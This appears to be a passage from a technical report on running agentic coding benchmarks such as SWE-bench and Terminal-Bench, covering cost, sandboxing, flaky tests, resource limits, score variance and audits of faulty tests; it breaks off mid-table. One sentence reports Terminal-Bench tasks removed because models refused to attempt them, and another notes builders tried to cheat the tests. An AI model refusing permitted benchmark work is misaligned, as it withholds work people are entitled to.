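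Tests run much more slowly when the computer's processor is not the type the images were built for. The standard SWE-bench images are for x86_64 processors, so a recent Mac has to emulate one by translating each instruction as the program runs. On a MacBook Pro with an M3 Pro chip, running the tests for 11 reference solutions took 552 seconds with emulation, 6.3 times as long as the 87 seconds it took with images built for the Mac's own arm64 processor. The verdicts were the same for all 11. But only 1,798 of the 2,294 tasks can run without emulation, because the others depend on packages that nobody has published for arm64. A complete evaluation would slow down by less than 6.3 times, since the model normally runs on the provider's computers, where emulation doesn't affect it.

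### Paying for the model's work

An agent's token use grows faster than its number of steps, because the model processes the whole conversation again at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 820,000 tokens over 40 steps and 3.2 million, almost four times as many, over 80. Providers usually charge less for cached tokens, which are text they have recently processed and stored, and this reduces the added cost.

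Vals AI publishes the average cost per task for dozens of models, most of them with the same simple scaffold. Multiplying by the number of tasks gives the approximate cost of one full run. The table also includes figures from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which covers some newer models:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Cost per task | One full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% | $1.29 | $645 |
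| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | SWE-bench Verified | 96.4% | $0.10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 96.2% | $1.15 | $575 |
| Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | $2.05 | $1,025 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 92.0% | $0.02 | $10 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 66.4% | $4.00 | $2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | $0.50 | $45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.3% | $1.34 | $119 |
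| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | $3.07 | $273 |

Renting a 32-core machine for a few hours costs little compared with the $645 for Claude Opus 5, but with the cheapest models the machine may cost as much as the model. Claude Opus 5 cost 13 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored only 0.6 points higher. It used about 40% more tokens, so most of the difference in cost came from the price per token.

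Models can use far more tokens on harder benchmarks. Based on Vals AI's average, Claude Fable 5 used about 360 million tokens on SWE-bench Verified. It used 6.4 billion on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of scientific tasks, though that total may include several attempts per task.

The scaffold also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, cost between $4 and $1,600 on one leaderboard, depending on the model, the scaffold and the token budget. The upper figure is $32 per task, eight times the highest average in Vals AI's list.

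Failed attempts can be especially expensive, because an agent that can't find the fault may keep searching until it reaches a limit. *SWE-Effi* (2025), a study of agents' use of resources, found that in one pairing of scaffold and model, unresolved attempts used over four times the resources of successful ones. If a success costs $0.10 and a failure $0.40, an agent that solves 80% of 500 tasks costs $80 to run, and one that solves 20% costs $170.

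Evaluators can't easily budget for token use task by task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that even leading models struggled to predict their own token use before starting. Setting a limit per task is more dependable than relying on these predictions. Epoch AI now stops a model after 2 million uncached or 20 million cached tokens and grades whatever it has written so far. It reports that models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

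Saving a model's output lets developers regrade it without paying to run the model again. Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies the agent's finished files into a separate container for grading and keeps them, so the developers can regrade them if someone later corrects a faulty test. SWE-bench patches can also be regraded, since the harness needs only the patch.

### Using fewer tasks

The most direct way to save money is to run fewer tasks. Running the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini instead of all 500 in SWE-bench Verified cuts the cost of the model's work by roughly 90%. Storage falls by less because the remaining tasks still need many of the shared layers. In Epoch AI's registry, SWE-bench Verified accounts for 22% of the tasks but 45% of the space.

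A smaller set also gives a less precise score. If a model solves 80% of a random sample of 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. With 50 tasks, it is about 11 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but not enough to separate the current leaders. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by three tasks out of 500, so a random sample of 50 would often show them tied or in the wrong order.

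Running a carefully chosen subset of tasks cuts costs, but less for agent benchmarks than for question-and-answer ones. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. The best reduction it reports for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which researchers achieved by keeping tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. The resulting score is useful for ranking models but no longer estimates how much of the full benchmark a model can solve. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a subset can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. A subset of SWE-bench made up mostly of Django tasks would have this problem. Evaluators also lose part of the saving if they repeat each task to reduce random variation.

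### One image for each project

SWE-smith stores far fewer images by reversing SWE-bench's order of work. Yang and colleagues first build one environment for a recent version of each project, then create many tasks inside it. They introduce faults by changing an operator, removing a loop, asking a language model to rewrite a function, or undoing an old pull request. A fault becomes a task if it makes at least one previously passing test fail. The 50,137 tasks need 125 images and about 295 GB of storage.

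SWE-smith estimates that SWE-bench's method would need 50 to 150 TB for 50,000 tasks, assuming 1 to 3 GB each. That overstates SWE-smith's advantage over well-packed images. Epoch AI's images average about 31 MB per task, or 1.6 TB for 50,000 tasks. SWE-smith would still need only about a fifth of that space, and probably less, because images for its 128 projects would need many more shared layers than images for SWE-bench's 12 projects.

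Yang and colleagues designed SWE-smith for training and consider it unsuitable for evaluation in its current form. The fail-to-pass tests stay in the project, where the agent can read them. A language model writes the issue descriptions from the fault and one of the tests, and nobody checks whether they are vague or give away the answer. Deleting the tests and reviewing the descriptions would fix both problems, but there are thousands of descriptions, so reviewing them would take a lot of work.

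Losing the project's history is harder to make up for. To see how well old faults carry over, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 of SWE-bench's Django tasks in a single recent version of Django. They succeeded with 92, and 84 of those broke exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the original. Most of these faults can therefore share one environment. But the surrounding code has changed since the issues were written, so an issue's description may no longer fit the code. An agent also never has to deal with the old versions and dependencies that many programmers still use.

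### Isolation without containers

SWE-MiniSandbox, a system by Yuan and colleagues, keeps a separate environment for each task but doesn't use Docker. Instead, it uses two features of Linux. One gives each task its own arrangement of folders. The other, chroot, makes a chosen folder look like the top of the file system, so that programs inside can't see files elsewhere. Each task has a Python environment of about 100 MB, and all the tasks share one copy of Python itself. The system stores these environments as compressed archives and unpacks them when needed. Researchers whose university or company doesn't let them run containers can also use it.

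When Yuan and colleagues started 128 environments at once, preparation took about 24 seconds, compared with 89 seconds with Docker. When they started 256 on one machine, preparation took almost as long as with Docker (116 seconds compared with 124), and a complete attempt took longer (551 seconds compared with 431). Spreading the 256 over two machines reduced preparation to 21 seconds.

How much storage SWE-MiniSandbox saves depends on what it is compared with. Yuan and colleagues report that it needs 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, against 605 GB for ordinary images. The 605 GB is more than double LogicStar's figure for the original images, so it may count shared layers more than once. LogicStar's repacked images need about 33 GB unpacked, less than half as much as SWE-MiniSandbox. The saving is much clearer for SWE-smith, at 13.5 GB instead of 295 GB. Part of the difference is that SWE-bench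 needs a stored copy of the project for every task, while SWE-smith's tasks can do without one, according to SWE-MiniSandbox's documentation.

Some verdicts also changed. Nine SWE-bench Verified tasks failed many tests in the new environment for reasons that Yuan and colleagues could not easily diagnose, so they counted those tasks as passed. They also removed certain tests from six other tasks. When they graded the same patches both ways, SWE-MiniSandbox accepted every patch that the Docker harness accepted, plus 7 more from a small model (out of 74 accepted) and 11 more from a larger one. They traced all the extra acceptances to these known problems, which can shift a score by up to three points, an error that is tolerable in training but larger than the gaps between leading models.

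SWE-MiniSandbox runs only on Linux, can't handle tasks that modify the operating system's core, and is less suited to tasks that need complex networks. Its isolation is also weaker than a container's, so Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for potentially malicious code. They suggest using it for ordinary Python projects and containers for the rest.

*SWE-World* (2026) simulates the results of running code, so it needs no working environment. Its dataset covers 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects, including projects that nobody has managed to install. Simulation can provide more training material, but a benchmark that used it for grading would report predicted test results instead of real ones.

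## Does the same code get the same verdict twice?

Grading a finished patch again in the same image nearly always gives the same verdict. An agent that attempts the same tasks again usually gets a somewhat different score because it writes different code each time. The score also depends on how much memory and time the evaluator allows.

### Grading old patches again

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system uses scores on SWE-bench Verified tasks to decide which versions to develop further. Its creators published the records of 6,006 evaluations, each of one version's patch for one task. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests for 1,929 of them to check whether two of the project's results would hold: which version of the agent was best, and how the full system ranked against two reduced forms of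 it. Before collecting the data, they preregistered their methods and their prediction that both results would hold.

They graded each patch six times, each in a fresh container without a network connection. Three runs used four processors, and three used a quarter of one processor to imitate an overloaded machine. In exploratory follow-ups, they repeated everything on a second machine and then tried images that SWE-bench had rebuilt.

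| What changed | Verdicts that differed, out of 1,929 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs on one machine) | 2 (0.10%) |
| Processor time, from four processors to a quarter of one | 2 (0.10%) |
| The machine | 10 (0.52%) |
| The images, from the old ones to the rebuilt ones | 16 (0.83%) |
| Everything that had changed since the original evaluation | 23 (1.19%) |

Every row of the table except the first compares majority verdicts, meaning the verdict reached in at least two of three runs. The two unstable verdicts were both for one Sphinx task, and the same two changed when processor time was short.

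Both of the project's results held in every comparison. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so reversing their order would have taken at least 13 changed verdicts. The ranking of the three systems was less secure. Seven changes could have reversed the top two if they all narrowed the gap, and 23 verdicts differed from the archived ones. But 22 of those were for the full system, and the gains and losses on its best version cancelled out.

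This is weak evidence about narrow gaps between scores. If all 16 changes from the rebuilt images had gone in the same direction, they would have moved the average score by 0.8 points, which is the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified. Ding and colleagues also left the project's history as it was. In a live run, one changed verdict could lead the system to develop a different version, which would change every later step.

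The grading harness from 2024 and version 5.0.2 from 2026 gave the same verdicts on all 6,006 stored logs after Ding and colleagues added the markers that the newer version requires around the test output. Without the markers, the newer version rejected every log.

### Why some verdicts changed

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A verdict can also change because of environment drift, which happens when something the test relies on, such as a website or library, changes. The 23 verdicts that differed from the archive come from only four tasks.

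Seven of them concern astropy-7606, a task from the Astropy astronomy library, and result from a mistake in the list of required tests. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on its coding models, the list contains a test called `test_compose_roundtrip[]`, but the test program prints the name as `test_compose_roundtrip[unit0]`, so the harness counts the listed test as failed. SWE-bench removed the entry from its dataset in August 2026, so the same patches now pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code still downloads an older copy of the dataset that contains the entry.

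Nine more concern two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page. The original evaluations had a network connection and the reruns did not. Even with a connection, the tests might fail today. Poolside found that one Sphinx task, sphinx-8475, requests a page from a website that now refuses access.

The last seven patches are for django-10097. All 42 runs of these patches passed on the first machine, and all 42 failed on the second with database errors, as the original evaluations had. Repeating the tests on only one machine would not have revealed the inconsistency. Ding and colleagues used the same images and patches on both machines and could not determine the cause. Poolside found that some of this task's pass-to-pass tests failed even with the reference solution, because of a fault when Django closes its test database. It now ignores that error if nothing else goes wrong.

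Poolside describes two other causes that an image can't remove:

- Eight tasks from Requests, a library for contacting websites, use a public test site that sometimes returns errors when it is busy. Poolside runs its own copy of the site next to the tests.
- A task from Tokio, a library for the Rust language, always failed on Poolside's machines. One test expects an error when a connection closes at a certain moment, and the core of Poolside's operating system didn't report one. A container uses the host's core, so its image can't change this.

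Sixteen verdicts changed between the old images and the rebuilt ones. Eight were for Astropy patches that failed in every run with the old images and passed in every run with the new ones. The new images contain a different version of pytest, and the old logs show errors from the test program, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether pytest was responsible. The other eight involved tests that depend on timing or were already unstable. SWE-bench replaced all 200 images under the tag "latest" in August 2026, so a laboratory that requested them by tag instead of by digest could have switched to the new images without noticing.

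### Grading without a network connection

Disconnecting the container during grading protects the tests from changes to online packages, but it breaks any test that needs the network.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks, most of them because of such tests or clashing dependencies. It calculates that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on SWE-bench's own leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

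A closed network is more of a problem when it causes a benchmark to reject some correct patches and accept others. For example, a model might correctly fix a bug in a Go program using a library that is new to the project. Go's tools normally download a missing library when the tests start, but they can't do so without a connection. The program then doesn't compile, every test fails, and the benchmark marks the patch as wrong.

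Ding and colleagues tested how often this happens on SWE-Bench Pro, whose first version has an offline option. They took patches that the official graders had accepted and ran each one three times in each of these settings:

1. With a local copy of the packages that the patch requests, to imitate grading with a network.
2. Offline, with only what the task's image contains.
3. Offline, but with the patch's own packages added back.

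The sample contained 312 accepted patches from 120 tasks, of which 281 could be assessed. The three settings were identical for the 222 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript patches. They differed only for the 59 Go patches, which came from 25 tasks, and all 59 passed offline.

The offline option rejected none of the 59 patches, but the data are compatible with a rejection rate of up to about 5%. If it rejected a share p of such patches, the chance of seeing no rejections would be (1 − p)^59, which falls to 5% when p is 4.95%. Ding and colleagues had set out to test for a rate of 3%, and ruling that out would take 99 patches without a rejection. Both figures hold only if the patches are independent, but several of them repair the same fault. With the 25 tasks as the unit, the upper limit is 11.3% of tasks. Another 13 Go patches could not be assessed, and some of them may have failed because they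 needed something from the network.

Ding and colleagues then tried to add the remaining 63 Go tasks, but a flaky test led them to declare this part of the study inconclusive. Their rules required the reference solution to pass every baseline run, and on one task from Teleport, a program that controls access to servers, the solution crashed in one run out of three. Two patches written by models failed intermittently with the same crash.

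### When the package cache favours the reference solution

One way to grade offline is to store the necessary packages in advance. The builder installs the reference solution, records every package it needs and saves them in a cache. Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents, does this for SWE-Bench Pro. According to a note in its code, a correct patch may need a package version that the cache lacks.

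Ding and colleagues reconstructed this kind of cache for 11 Go tasks, chosen because the reference solution changes a package version. The reference solution failed on eight of the tasks with the plain offline option but passed on all 11 with the cache. However, 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed every run with the cache, and all six passed every run once the researchers added the patches' own packages.

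One of the tasks comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Three models each added a version of `semver`, a library that compares version numbers. The human programmer had not used those versions, so the cache did not contain them, and all three patches failed.

The 40% rejection rate applies only to these 11 tasks, not to the whole benchmark. But it shows that the usual check, which runs the reference solution and an empty change, can miss an environment that rejects correct patches for using different libraries. Researchers had adopted execution-based grading partly to stop penalising such differences.

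Providing each patch's own packages after the agent has finished would solve this, as long as the harness leaves out newer releases of the project itself, which may contain the fix. Ding and colleagues could not show that this is entirely safe, because one wrong patch passed in one run of the setting that allows extra packages. No packages had been added for that patch, so a flaky test is the likelier explanation. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, instead blocks only the sites that host code and keeps the package servers available. SWE-Bench Pro's own second version keeps the network on during grading.

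### Extra memory can prevent crashes or make tasks easier

The experiments so far used finished patches. When an agent works on a task from the start, its container's limits affect what it can do. This matters especially in Terminal-Bench. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill et al., 2026) describes version 2.0 as a set of 89 difficult tasks. An agent may have to compile a large program or train a small model, which takes far more memory than editing a few lines of Django.

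Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, which were mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

Software that runs containers has one setting for the memory it guarantees to a container and another for the limit at which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so a brief rise in memory use above that amount ended the attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerates such rises.

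Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold in six resource settings, from this strict one to no limit. The score was 6 points higher without limits than in the strict setting. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if resources had no effect.

| Resources | Container errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
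| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. They hardly affected the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would not have produced a correct solution anyway.

Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from tasks the agent could now solve with methods that need a lot of memory.

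Which model looks better can depend on the memory limit. In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a kind of statistical model), some models begin by installing several large Python libraries. Under a strict limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory.

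Anthropic recommends that benchmark builders publish the guaranteed amount and the limit for each task, and choose them so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount achieved this. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

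The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic found the same pattern with its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Evaluators still use very different settings. Poolside gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 processors, 48 GB of memory and three hours, and compared its models' results with scores that other companies had published. Some of Poolside's scores may be higher than they would be with the recommended resources, but measuring the difference would require a second run with those resources.

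### How a time limit can penalise a slow agent

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged across scaffolds from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. When an attempt reaches the time limit, the harness still grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of these attempts passed.

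GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly helped the models solve the same tasks faster.

Given more time, smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks at first but levelled off well below the leaders. The UK government's AI Security Institute finds that newer models gain more than older ones from extra computing, so tests with a fixed computing budget can increasingly understate what they can do.

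A time limit is reasonable if speed matters to the agent's users, but it also makes the score depend on how quickly the model's provider responds. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured the effect. An outside evaluator can't reserve dedicated servers as easily as the company that owns the model.

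### The same agent in ten runs

An agent's score varies between runs even when the evaluator changes nothing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Two runs usually differ by less than that. The standard deviation, the typical distance of one run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two randomly chosen runs differ by about 1.7 points on average, so a 2-point improvement in a single run is unconvincing.

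Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it should always pick the most likely word, so every run should be identical. In practice the scores varied at least as much, and one combination ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at zero. A computer rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it divides up the work and which other requests it handles at the same time. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one ranks first.

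One task, django\_\_django-9296, shows how a tiny difference between runs can lead to a different result. The issue asks for a new method in Paginator, the Django class that splits long lists into pages. In two runs at zero temperature, a model wrote the same 93 tokens. It then wrote that it would search for the Paginator class in the first run, and that it would check Django's source code in the second. As a result, it searched a single file in the first run and a whole folder in the second. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second read more of the code and solved the task.

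Repeating the evaluation reduces the effect of chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between them at the usual 5% significance level:

| Real difference | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
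| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These numbers follow from a short formula:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

Averages also don't show how consistently an agent solves the same task. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt on average with one of the scaffolds. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Someone who relies on an agent without checking its work may care most about the 15.5%.

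### How precise is a score of 80%?

If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks in one run, and the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

If an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is 1.8 points. This covers chance in both the choice of tasks and the agent's single attempt at each one. Suppose the agent always solves 350 of the tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, for an average of 400. The standard deviation from one run to the next is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1 point. The rest of the 1.8 points comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the 1-point part.

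The results of Bjarnason and colleagues agree with this. For a model that averaged 63.5%, the formula gives 2.2 points, but the model's scores varied from run to run by only 1.1 points because it consistently solved or failed most tasks.

So their ranges don't apply to today's best models on SWE-bench Verified. At 97%, the formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points, and the variation between runs can't be larger than that. Scores on harder and smaller benchmarks are much less certain. Terminal-Bench 3.0 began with 74 tasks, and its two best agents scored 34.4% and 33.8%. With one attempt per task, the standard error of such a score would be 5.5 points. Several attempts per task would only partly reduce it.

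The formula leaves out anything that affects many tasks in the same direction, such as a memory limit, a rebuilt image or a blocked network. As Anthropic points out, the errors these cause add to the 1.8 points. Averaging more runs on the same machine doesn't remove them. The formula also assumes every verdict is correct, so it doesn't account for faulty tests.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

The original Terminal-Bench launched with 80 tasks. One, which involved downloading a video, broke when YouTube changed its protection against bots, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*. For version 2.0, released in November 2025, the builders reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, tried to cheat the tests, and pinned the images. Within months, the new version had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks.

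Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks using three AI agents. The first gathered each task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' reports. The second classified any fault and proposed a repair, and the third ran the reference solution and challenged the second agent's conclusion. The benchmark's maintainers then decided what to change.

They repaired 28 tasks, some of which had more than one kind of fault:

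- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- In 12, something outside the task had changed, such as a package or a website. Pinned images had not prevented this because the tasks could still use the internet.
- In 8, the memory, time or other resources were too tight for a valid solution to finish reliably.

In polyglot-c-py, an agent has to write one file that works as both a Python and a C program. Checking the C part requires compiling the file, which can leave a second file in the same folder. Poolside found that the test rejected any folder with an extra file, although the instructions did not forbid one. After the maintainers changed the test, the average success rate rose from 5% to 80%.

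Some repairs lowered scores. In overfull-hbox, a typesetting task, a broken build had left the test with nothing to compare the agent's work against, so the test accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the task's success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

The maintainers released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May 2026. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, according to the maintainers' release notes. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mainly helped agents capable of solving them.

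A version 2.0 ranking is therefore a fair guide to the broad order of those agents. But if one model is scored on 2.0 and another on 2.1, the change of version could affect the scores more than the difference between the models does. Repairs to the environment alone can change scores this much. The Chinese company Z.ai had earlier published its own corrected version and reported that such repairs raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%.

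More faults may remain. Buchanan and colleagues compared the AI agents' findings with the final list of repaired tasks. The agents had identified 71% of the tasks on the list, and 57% of the tasks they had flagged were on it. The researchers also tried the method on 34 tasks from a collection of other benchmarks that was still in development. The agents flagged 14 tasks. Human reviewers confirmed that 12 of these were faulty and found several faults that the agents had missed.

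For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers recalibrated the resource limits with Anthropic's method. They first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. But generous limits can make an evaluation expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still ran out of time on some tasks.

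According to Snorkel AI, which contributes to the benchmark, the maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, leaving 66. They removed two because the newest models always solved them, two because models refused to attempt them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

From this version on, Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how much of an old evaluation has to be redone. If the first number changes, the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, and evaluators have to run the agents again. If only the second number changes, the tests have changed, and evaluators can regrade the agents' saved work. A change in the third number covers documentation and similar details, and old scores remain valid. The move from 3.0 to 4.0 changed both the tasks and the resources, so every agent needed a new run.

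## Do the tests accept right solutions and reject wrong ones?

A test can give the same result every time and still be wrong. It can fail code that does what the task requires (a false rejection), which lowers a model's score, or pass code that doesn't (a false acceptance), which raises it. Audits in 2026 found both errors in the leading benchmarks.

### How the two errors change a score

Suppose a model really solves a share s of the tasks. If the tests reject a share r of right solutions and accept a share a of wrong ones, then:

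measured score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

Suppose the tests reject 10% of right solutions (r) and accept 15% of wrong ones (a). A weak model that really solves 20% of the tasks then scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%, and a strong model that solves 90% scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 82.5%. The errors raise the weak model's score and lower the strong one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 52.5. As models go from failing most tasks to solving nearly all of them, false rejections replace false acceptances as the main source of error.

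Early work concentrated on wrong solutions that passed the tests. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues published EvalPlus, a method for adding tests to HumanEval, which had fewer than eight per problem. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altered these automatically to make many more, and ran the reference solution on each input to get the correct output. The result, HumanEval+, had about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the answers that HumanEval had accepted was wrong. The new tests also exposed mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

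Generating test inputs and taking the right answers from the reference solution suits short functions, because almost any list is a valid input for a function such as `has_close_elements`. This method is much harder to apply to a repair in Django, which may affect a web page, a database query and an error message. The reference solution may also do things that the issue never asked for. Repository-level benchmarks have therefore relied mostly on the projects' own tests and on people to check them.

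### What the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified missed

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench meant to exclude tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. According to *RealSWE* (2026), which builds on the same tasks, 93 professional developers with Python experience reviewed a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task independently, and in August 2024 OpenAI released the 500 tasks that remained. In their study for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain were confident that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed, partly because each task comes from a change that the project's maintainers had accepted.

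OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found more. The company ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the description did not mention.
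- In 26, the tests checked for extra functions that the description did not request.
- Seven had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The selection also made false acceptances hard to find, because models tend to pass tasks that accept wrong answers, and such tasks would rarely have been among the 138.

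One of the 49 is the pylint task described earlier, pylint-4551, whose tests import a function that isn't named in the issue. In sympy-18199, the tests cover work that the model was not asked to do. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. The issue given to the model is that the function doesn't return zero as a solution when the remainder is zero. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and extended the function to non-prime values of p, and the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often made the described repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

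A test can also be too strict about a single value. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes django-16667, in which one of Django's form widgets crashes with an `OverflowError`, Python's error for a number that is too large. Thirteen of the 15 patches in the study stopped the crash by adding this error to the code that already handled similar ones. All 15 failed the test because it requires a particular return value that the issue does not state.

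### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. This benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The 731 public problems come from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. Hidden tests can depend on names that the issue doesn't mention, so people added a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces to each issue.

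In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately. In one, AI agents examined the project and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they read the filter's analysis. They found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

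- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the instructions leave open.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The first three kinds of flaw make the tests reject right solutions, and the last makes them accept wrong ones. The two groups disagreed most about low coverage, which the agents judged to be the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more flaws.

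A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), suggests that the total depends heavily on how serious a flaw has to be. A panel of AI models looked for tests that demand more than the task states. It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%), but rated most of the problems as mild. Counting only significant problems lowers the totals to 39 tasks (8%) in SWE-bench Verified, which is within Epoch AI's range, and 115 (16%) in SWE-Bench Pro. The models agreed only moderately, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their verdicts on single tasks are uncertain.

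### How can a model pass a broken task?

OpenAI's overall estimate was that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. If broken tasks rejected every answer, no model could score above 70%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so at least 10 points of it came from tasks that OpenAI counts as broken. The three published estimates give:

| Estimate | Broken tasks | Highest possible score if they reject everything | Broken tasks that the best model must have passed |
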